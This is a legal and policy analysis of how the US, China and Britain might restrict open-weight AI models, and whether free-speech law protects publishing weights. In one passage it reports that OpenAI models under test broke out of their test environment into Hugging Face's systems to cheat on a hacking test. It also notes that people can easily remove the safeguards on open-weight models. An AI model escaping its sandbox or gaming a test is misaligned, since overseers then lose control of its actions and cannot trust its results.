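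The word "clear" in that headline slightly overstates what happened. The companies had filled in a form under a temporary scheme, and the controls they had supposedly cleared were still a draft. The registrations also changed little for foreign users, who had been using and downloading DeepSeek's models for years.

If the final list follows the draft, a Chinese developer would face a small burden that gives the government a record, much like an American programmer who published encryption source code after 2000 and had to email the government the web address. But the American could send the email and post the code at once, whereas a Chinese company would need a licence first, even if the ministry promises to grant it. The ministry could delay a particular model by deciding that it did not qualify for the automatic route, since normal review of a licence for restricted technology can take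 30 working days. A model trained on "core data" presumably could not be published at all. Once the weights were published, they would be public technology and the ministry could no longer control them.

### Controlling access and controlling transfer

The two countries' measures divide the same activities quite differently:

| | Answering foreign users' prompts | Giving the weights to a foreign customer | Publishing the weights |
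|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (announced January 2025, never enforced) | Not covered | Licence for the largest closed models, with an exception for allies | Not covered |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 12 to 30, 2026) | Licence | Licence | Probably outside the EAR once published |
| China's draft list (October 2026) | Not covered | Licence for restricted models | Automatic licence |

These choices follow from each government's fears. Officials in Washington worried about what users could do with Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Keeping the weights in the country would not have helped, because a hacker needs only the models' answers. Officials in Beijing worried about losing the technology itself and companies like Manus, and selling answers to foreign customers transfers neither. A ban on access would also have cut off the money Chinese developers earn from those customers.

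Under control over access, one company can switch a model off within hours, and a government can reverse the restriction just as quickly. But it also affected thousands of American customers whom the letter was not about. Control over transfer spares those customers, but it works only if the ministry acts before the weights leave. It also does not prevent distillation, since a foreign competitor could still collect a restricted model's answers through the API. A competitor would seldom need to distill a Chinese model, though, because the developers of three of the four in Rong's comparison had already put the weights online.

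## Can weights that are already public still be restricted?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and put its weights online on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Between those dates, American officials accused the company of stealing American technology and threatened it with sanctions, but they could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing the weights. Since then, any restriction on Kimi K3 has had to target the people who store, run or use it.

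Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are things many users depend on and few companies supply, such as data centres big enough to run the model. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. American officials have considered several versions since 2025, most of which would not have restricted the file itself.

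### From Hawley's bill to the threats against Moonshot

The first and bluntest proposal came in January 2025, when Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology developed in China, days after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model alarmed American investors. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. Someone in the United States who downloaded DeepSeek's weights from a Chinese server would arguably be importing them. The ban would be harder to apply to downloads from an American server, because they bring nothing into the country. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

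Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four other measures that officials considered in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply,
- an official advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models,
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, and
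- rules against Chinese open-weight models under the department's powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who thought regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. The Entity List came up again in June 2026. A panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

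Kimi K3 revived the idea a month later. Independent rankings put it second or third in the world, and it was cheaper than its American rivals. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and one said the company had also used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The same officials defended open-weight models in general, so their complaint was about how Moonshot had made its model rather than its decision to release it.

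Some people who might have gained from the accusation did not support it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

Little happened to Moonshot's model after that. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly did not cover open models after their release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. None appears to have been added since. In November officials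 were discussing the much milder idea of making American companies disclose that they use Chinese models.

### What an Entity List designation would forbid

The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they download from it. News reports often wrongly describe a designation as a ban on using the company's models. Axios wrote that it would "effectively cut off U.S. access" without a licence, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) gave much the same account.

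According to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) from BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, and adding a company to the Entity List does not prohibit buying from that company. If the department listed Moonshot, an American could still download Kimi K3, run it, alter it and sell a product built on it.

Paying Moonshot to use its hosted version would probably be lawful too, because the export rules do not forbid payments to a listed company unless they are connected to an unlawful transaction. But the customer's prompts would go to Moonshot, so an engineer who pasted in controlled source code would be exporting it to a listed company. So would an engineer who privately sent Moonshot controlled software. The exclusion for published material would normally cover ordinary code posted on an open website, even if Moonshot then used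 it.

Treasury sanctions, the other measure Bessent mentioned, go much further. They freeze a listed company's assets and forbid Americans almost all dealings with it.

| What an American does | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under full Treasury sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and runs the free weights | Allowed | Unclear |
| Pays to use the developer's hosted model | Generally allowed | Generally forbidden |
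| Sends the developer chips or controlled code | Needs a licence, usually refused | Generally forbidden |

The entry is unclear because the emergency law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials." Someone accused of downloading a sanctioned company's weights would have a better claim to this exemption than Legion LegalTech had against the Anthropic letter. Federal judges relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers model weights.

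An Entity List designation could still discourage Americans from using a model. BIS treats every transaction with a listed company as a "Red Flag" and advises caution, and a large company's lawyers may well choose a different model to avoid a dispute over export law. The designation would also make it harder for the developer to get American technology for its next model. The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* reported in July that BIS was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained advanced American chips. But a listing would not affect how well the published weights work, or require anyone to delete them.

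### The website that stores the file and the cloud that runs it

Most people download open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American company subject to US law. The Commerce Department could try to stop the company from distributing a Chinese model under the supply-chain powers that officials considered using in 2025. These powers let the department prohibit dealings in information technology from a "foreign adversary" if it finds that they pose an unacceptable risk.

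In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already there. People who had the software could lawfully keep using it, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A ban on Kimi K3 would leave every existing copy working as well as before, because model weights don't need updates, and Americans could still find the file on foreign websites. The supply-chain powers also rest on the same emergency law as most sanctions, so Hugging Face could invoke that law's exemption for informational materials.

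Cloud companies are a better chokepoint for the largest models. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up more than a terabyte, so holding them in memory requires at least 13 standard 80-gigabyte Nvidia chips. Someone with a 100-megabit home connection could download the weights in about a day and keep them on an ordinary hard drive. But to run the model at a useful speed, they would almost certainly have to rent chips from a data centre or pay a company that already runs it.

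An executive order that officials considered in 2025 would have applied to cloud companies that host Chinese models. They would have had to guarantee that a model had no hidden flaws, which nobody knows how to do for one with trillions of parameters. A company that also had to pay for any breach would probably have dropped Chinese models. But the order would not have stopped businesses from running the models on their own chips, or people from using foreign clouds or running a small enough model on a laptop.

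In November 2026, the government issued a rule on cloud computing, though for a different purpose (BIS, 2026). The rule is meant to stop people from getting around chip restrictions by using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. It may slow the next Chinese model, but it does not limit what Americans can do with Kimi K3.

### Business users and government buyers

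*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The plan would cover companies like Airbnb, which uses Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to run its customer service agent. According to the story, it was unclear how much support the plan had.

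Because a disclosure rule wouldn't forbid anything, it would work only if customers cared which models companies used, or if companies feared that they would. It would also depend on companies honestly reporting which model they had started from, and the coding tool Cursor had already drawn criticism for using a Chinese model without crediting it. Officials would need to decide when a modified model stops counting as Chinese. Perplexity, an American company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove Chinese censorship and released the result under a new name. A rule that covered only the original model would be easy to avoid, while one that covered every model derived from it would require companies to trace the origins of models that may have passed through several developers.

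Congress faced the same problem when it restricted which AI the military can use. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 targets AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the prohibition also covers AI used to carry out defence contracts, "successor AI", and companies in which High Flyer indirectly owns 20%.

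The act also defines a wider group of "covered" AI companies, which includes those on the government's consolidated list of restricted parties. That list includes the Entity List, so a company's being added to the Entity List could matter more to a defence contractor than to others who download the same model.

Purchasing rules are the easiest of these measures to justify, because a government has to choose its suppliers anyway and has obvious reasons to keep an adversary's software out of military systems. The rules can also affect a contractor's other work, if it would rather use one model throughout its business than keep a separate one for defence. But most businesses have no defence contracts, and the act doesn't stop them from using DeepSeek.

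### The case for limits

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites May research showing that people can quickly and easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. He also cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best hosted ones. If that gap holds, abilities that a hosted model's provider can monitor and block today will be available within months in open-weight models, whose use nobody can monitor.

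Uren gives an example of what such a model might do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models on hacking tasks with their safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Uren expects open-weight models to be able to do this before long. Kimi K3 did not seem capable of it yet, since a joint British and American evaluation that month found its hacking ability significantly below that of other leading models.

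Officials also worry about rewarding theft. If a company can copy much of an expensive model through distillation and give the copy away, the original developer may struggle to recover its research costs. Sharma, who raises a concern about dependence, compares Chinese AI companies to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and argues that they give the weights away to sell the services around them.

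These concerns are reasonable, but they support different measures. Limits on misuse need to reach criminals and hostile governments. The threat of sanctions might deter distillation, but it can't remove abilities a published model already has. The best argument for discouraging business use is concern about dependence, which would apply even if Chinese models were safe and their developers had copied nothing.

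### Security work and competition

The Hugging Face break-in also gave opponents of a ban their best example. To investigate, the company needed to give a model the attackers' actual commands and code. Safeguards on the hosted models it tried blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

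This shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It doesn't show that the model has to be Chinese, but there were few good American alternatives at the time. Some security firms get special access to the strongest hosted models, though a company under attack may not have time to apply.

On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibiting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine. They also argued that open models keep prices down and stop customers from getting locked into one supplier. On distillation, they wanted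 targeted action against unlawful copying rather than restrictions on the technique.

Several of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta publishes such models itself. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs, which sell hosted models, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that those labs or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months.

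### Anthropic's position and the problem of testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied in late July that his company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models. He considered them a public good as long as they lacked dangerous capabilities. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This may be the best argument against such a restriction. It also wouldn't stop the Chinese government from using a powerful model for surveillance or war, whether or not anyone published the weights.

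Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Both sides may be right about their own examples. A software company that finds a flaw can often fix it within days, so giving defenders the same tools as attackers makes sense. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. This is a good reason to test models for particular dangers, as Amodei's proposal would, instead of making one judgement about all open weights.

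His critics still have grounds for suspicion, even though he opposes a ban. If a hosted model fails a safety test, its provider may still be able to offer it with filters and restricted access, which is not an option for an open-weight model. The same test could therefore keep many more open models off the market than hosted ones, which would help Anthropic's business. The test may still be justified, because open models may in fact be riskier.

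Testing before release also works only if developers submit their models for it. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and hopes that China would cooperate, at least on biological weapons. If a Chinese company published a dangerous model without testing it, the United States would again have to rely on pressuring websites, cloud companies and users.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights. That is true of a ban meant to keep the model away from everyone, but less so of one aimed at large American companies, which have lawyers and auditors and could lose a lot by breaking the law. Such a ban might work quite well, but mostly against companies like these, which are the users officials worry about least.

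China could also reduce the supply of new models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by the Washington research group CNAS (2026), describes Beijing's draft export controls as a sign of a possible shift away from open weights. However, the draft promises automatic licences for open releases.

### A ban on possession

Britain has proposed making it a crime even to possess certain models. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would ban possessing, making, adapting or supplying an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The House of Lords was still considering the bill at the start of 2026, and the government's large majority in the Commons made it likely to pass.

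British law already prohibited the images themselves. The new offence would let prosecutors act against someone who had the generator even if they found no images made with it. It covers electronic files as well as complete programs, so it could apply to a set of altered weights.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the generator to do. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion would not be covered just because a criminal could misuse it, but a version retrained to make abuse images would be. This resembles the primary-purpose test for tools that break digital locks, except that the American law on those tools does not punish people for merely having one.

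Even this narrow ban created a problem for people trying to prevent abuse, because a developer who checks whether a model can produce illegal images risks creating one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child-protection organisations, run these checks.

The approach would be hard to extend to a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3. Having a generator built for child abuse images is good evidence of a criminal purpose, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to keep one. Having a copy of Kimi K3 is very weak evidence, since a hospital or a hotel-booking company could be using the same file as a hacker.

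## Does free speech law protect publishing code or weights?

In the United States, someone legally barred from publishing a file can argue that the ban violates the First Amendment, which stops the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". The First Amendment binds only the government, so this argument does not work against a website that chooses to delete a file. But defendants can raise it when a company sues them under a statute such as the DMCA, because the court would be enforcing a ban that Congress wrote.

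People have argued that free speech law protects publishing encryption programs, DeCSS and gun files. Several judges agreed that code can be speech, but no federal appeals court ruling that still stands in those cases has struck down a restriction. Both sides of the debate over model weights now rely on these decisions.

### How courts test a restriction on speech

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all. If it does, the government may still be able to restrict it, and the court chooses a test according to what the law is aimed at:

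| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its subject or message | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law is aimed at something else but restricts some speech along the way | The law serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts little more speech than necessary |

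Intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a protester who had burned his draft card. The government needed people to keep their cards so that it could run the draft, and this need was unrelated to any message they sent by burning them. The choice of test often decides the case, because governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and win under intermediate scrutiny.

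Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the government can justify this kind of order only if publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a federal judge thought an article about hydrogen bomb design met that standard, and he barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing it. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

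A requirement to get a licence before publishing is also a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing, but it set conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor also had to go to court and prove that the law didn't protect the film, and the court had to rule promptly.

### The encryption cases

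As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department required a licence before he could publish the source code and, at first, the paper describing his method. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them, much as mathematicians use equations. Its ruling covered only encryption source code as cryptographers use it. The court found that the export rules did not meet the conditions for a licensing scheme. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, an application could wait indefinitely once referred to the President, and applicants had no adequate way to get a judge to review a refusal.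 The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building encryption machines, even if academics sometimes shared it to show how their machines worked.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion within a few months, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place because the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. People still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established that code is speech, although no court has to follow the withdrawn opinion.

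*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law, but export rules restricted this. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court chose intermediate scrutiny and said judges should consider what the code does when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. Because the export rules had just changed, it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they were valid.

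An obvious weakness of *Junger*, which the law professor Orin Kerr pointed out at the time, is that almost any object conveys information about itself. Taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make every padlock a form of speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes a narrower lesson from the encryption cases, which is that code can be speech but isn't speech merely because it is code.

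### Why Corley lost even though code was speech

When Eric Corley appealed the order to stop posting DeCSS, the Second Circuit agreed with him that programmers can use code to communicate with each other, even object code, because some programmers can read it. But it held that the instructions a program gives to a computer are never speech, and that a program doesn't become speech just because a person has to click on something to make it run.

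DeCSS therefore both showed programmers how to decrypt a DVD and decrypted DVDs itself. The court held that the trafficking ban applied to the program only because of what it did, so the ban had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. It found that preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial interest. Corley objected that the order also stopped people from using DeCSS to explain their ideas, and that Congress could have found a narrower way to prevent piracy. The court answered that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive law possible.

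Under this reasoning, anyone who publishes a working program will probably lose if the government's reason for restricting it concerns what the program does. The program's expression and function are in the same file, so the government can't stop people from running it without also stopping programmers from sharing it. Corley could still explain the weaknesses of the DVD lock in an article.

DeCSS posters won on free-speech grounds in one later ruling. In 2004, the California Court of Appeal found that the DVD lock was probably no longer a secret and held that the preliminary order against Andrew Bunner was an unlawful prior restraint. The holding depended on the failure of the trade secret claim, so it is little help to someone who violates a valid statute.

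### *Green v. Department of Justice*

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, challenged section 1201 more directly in 2016. Green wanted to break digital locks for security research and publish a book about it, including code. Huang wanted to sell a device for saving and editing digital video, and to publish its code. The device would have had to get around HDCP, which encrypts video sent from a player to a screen.

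The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Green and Huang twice. In 2022 it upheld a refusal to suspend the law while the case continued. By then the government had told the court that Green's book would not break the law, so there was no prosecution for the court to prevent. Huang's code would have broken the law, and the court applied much the same reasoning as in *Corley*. It assumed that the code was speech, found that the law targeted the code's ability to break a lock, and thought Huang was unlikely to win under intermediate scrutiny.

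In August 2024 the court rejected the researchers' broader claim that section 1201 was unconstitutional on its face. They argued that it prohibited too much lawful speech, and that requiring people to ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption was a prior restraint. The court held that they had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to justify striking down the whole law. It also held that the exemption process was not censorship, because the Librarian makes general rules for classes of works instead of approving each person's speech. People can still challenge the law as applied to their own speech.

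The government's concession about Green's book may matter as much as either ruling, because it suggests that researchers can legally describe a broken lock in detail and include some code. The concession doesn't help someone like Huang, whose code is meant to be run.

### The gun files

Courts have not decided whether files for 3D-printing a gun are speech. In 2015, a Texas judge refused to suspend the federal export rules for Defense Distributed. The judge assumed that the files were speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal on national security grounds without deciding the free-speech question. A dissenting judge thought the rules were probably an unlawful prior restraint.

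A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a licensed or registered gun manufacturer, a digital file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for several years over which should hear the case, and the Third Circuit ruled in February 2026.

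Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover code that is purely functional. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use, while a program can make something happen without expressing anything. Otherwise, she suggested, people could claim a right to distribute ransomware. Whoever wants protection must show that the restricted use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. A court should consider

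- what kind of code it is,
- how people use it,
- who is communicating with whom,
- what the code is for, and
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed had not given the court enough information to answer these questions. Its complaint listed many kinds of file, including some plain text about gun laws, but did not explain which could program a printer or what ideas they expressed. The trial judge had invited the group to add these details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether any of the files were speech or whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint.

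The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). That headline is slightly misleading, because the court left the law in force but did not hold that it complied with the First Amendment. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* more accurately describes the ruling as one about the allegations in this complaint. The Supreme Court told New Jersey to answer Defense Distributed's petition by October 26 (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but it does not seem to have decided yet whether to take the case.

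The petition asks the justices to settle a real disagreement. Under *Junger*, all source code gets some protection, so the government has to justify restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a publisher who can't show that the code is expressive loses before the government has to justify the restriction. The difference could easily decide a case about model weights, which are harder to present as expression than source code is.

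### Are weights a way for people to communicate?

No court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. The closest cases concern what AI models produce. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's replies were speech. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures. Even a final ruling on a model's output would not settle whether someone has a right to publish the model.

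Rozenshtein concludes that weights fall outside the First Amendment in most situations, because people can't understand them by reading them and so publish them mainly for machines to use. Someone who knows a little of the programming language Python can read the source code for a small model and see what it does, but the model's weights are a list of numbers that even an expert can't interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though they think it probably does protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because engineers read and discuss them.

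In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because neither side had given evidence of people using it to communicate. Mark and Scher, who compare weights to object code, incorrectly write that the court refused to protect it. The Second Circuit did protect object code when programmers shared it with each other. The precedents are therefore somewhat more favorable to protecting weights than Mark and Scher suggest, although hardly anyone reads weights even in the limited way that some programmers read object code.

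In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) objects that people can't read most electronic speech in its raw form either. A CD is a pattern of tiny marks, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers until a program decodes it. He also argues that weights are data, not instructions, and that the instructions are in the program that uses the weights to run the model.

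The comparison with a CD is only partly convincing. A CD player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, but running a model doesn't recover any particular message that its developer put there. The distinction between data and instructions doesn't help much either, because a gun design is also data, and judges have still been concerned with what a printer can do with it. Paradis has a better case when a model has memorised a text, since the weights then contain something a reader could recover and understand. But a developer could hardly rely on this, because it would be claiming a right to distribute someone else's work, such as a J.K. Rowling novel.

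### The developer's choices

Paradis also argues that developers express themselves through their choice of training data. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a social media company can engage in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if it uses algorithms to do so. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on transcripts from MSNBC, a more liberal channel. Paradis reasons that if the training texts are speech and choosing them is expression, the finished model should have at least as much protection, and laws restricting its distribution should face strict scrutiny.

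In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reject this view of models. They note that developers design a general-purpose model to produce almost anything a user wants, including facts the developers don't know and opinions they don't share. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although presumably no one at OpenAI had anything to say about them. Such a model doesn't convey a message from its makers to the public, as a newspaper's selection of articles does.

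Both descriptions fit some models. A developer that trains a model to argue for a political party has made an expressive choice, and a law against distributing that model because of its politics should face strict scrutiny. By contrast, a developer that collects most of the public web and trains a model to answer any question has made many technical choices but few that a reader would recognise as opinions. Developers also give their models a personality and values through later training, but a law that restricts models for their ability to design a virus isn't aimed at those values.

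*Moody* also leaves more room for doubt than Paradis acknowledges. The Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to every use of an algorithm. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI system to remove hateful posts and lets the system decide what counts as hateful. Training involves similar delegation, because the developer sets the goal and an automatic process finds the weights.

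The argument is also awkward for AI companies in other lawsuits. Paradis describes a language model as an encoded representation of the speech it was trained on, which is close to what GEMA argued and OpenAI denied in the Munich lyrics case.

### Information for researchers and users

During NTIA's 2024 inquiry into open weights, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which both support an open internet, led a joint comment warning that export controls on weights could hinder scientific debate. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Researchers examine weights to learn how a model represents facts or why it refuses a request, which they can't do through a chat window.

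Rozenshtein replies that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe something. Krause's opinion also makes a broad right to share information harder to defend. Defense Distributed had relied on a 2011 Supreme Court decision that described creating and sharing information as speech. Krause read that decision as addressing a law that discriminated between points of view, not as protecting all information. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products even though they are full of information.

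The Third Circuit's test still gives some researchers a chance, because it depends on how people use the code. A university group that publishes a small model with a paper, so that colleagues can check its findings about the weights, could identify its audience and explain what it was communicating. A company that uploads a model for businesses to run would find that much harder. Even if the researchers passed this test, they could still lose. If the government restricted the model because of what it could do, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*, and might decide that the researchers could share the weights privately instead.

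Users may have rights too. People use AI models to write, translate and look things up, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases part of its case on a right to information. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. He compares this to a ban on selling a video game, which could violate the First Amendment even if the game's object code is not itself speech. But he thinks most users would be unaffected because they use hosted models. This argument is weaker for people who need a private copy, such as a journalist who doesn't want a company to see notes from a confidential source.

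### Which test would a restriction on weights face?

If a court treated weights as speech, the result would probably depend on the government's reason for restricting them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended a California bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic uses such as making biological weapons. They argued that it should face intermediate scrutiny because it concerned what a model could do. They accepted that a ban on models that criticise the government would be unconstitutional. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to both laws, but says the government can sometimes satisfy it when national security is at stake.

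Courts seem more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a law about dangerous abilities, because appeals courts have consistently applied it to working code. The result for a ban on Chinese open-weight models is harder to predict. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, mainly because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data about Americans. That reason doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on an American company's own computers, because the model's developer never sees the data. If officials instead justified the ban by citing Chinese propaganda in a model's answers, they would be objecting to its message, and a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

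Moonshot probably couldn't challenge such a ban, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Hugging Face and American users could challenge it. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's decisions together leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

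### Could a licence requirement be unlawful if weights are only a tool?

A licensing scheme can violate the First Amendment even if the thing that needs a licence is not speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a mayor had unlimited power to decide which newspapers could put vending machines on public pavements. Newspapers need the machines to reach their readers, so the mayor could have punished papers that criticised him by refusing them permits. The Supreme Court held that the Plain Dealer could challenge the rule without first applying for a permit.

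A developer could make a similar argument about weights. Many people now use language models to produce and find speech, and an official who decides which models anyone may publish could favour those whose answers suit the government. The developer would only have to prove that the law gave officials the power to do this, not that they had done it.

But *Lakewood* applies only when the licence is closely enough connected to expression. The Supreme Court said that building permits normally fall outside the rule, even though an official could misuse one to punish a newspaper. In *Bernstein*, the majority saw a close connection between encryption source code and expression, but the dissenting judge saw very little. Models are hard to classify because people use them for accounting and protein design as well as for writing. A rule that covered only language models would be easier to challenge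 than one that covered all powerful AI systems.

Even if the *Lakewood* rule applied, the government could still require licences as long as it limited its officials' discretion. Mark and Scher therefore expect a system for approving model releases to survive a challenge. They are much less confident about a system for classifying AI research as secret, which they think courts would treat like the attempt to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers.

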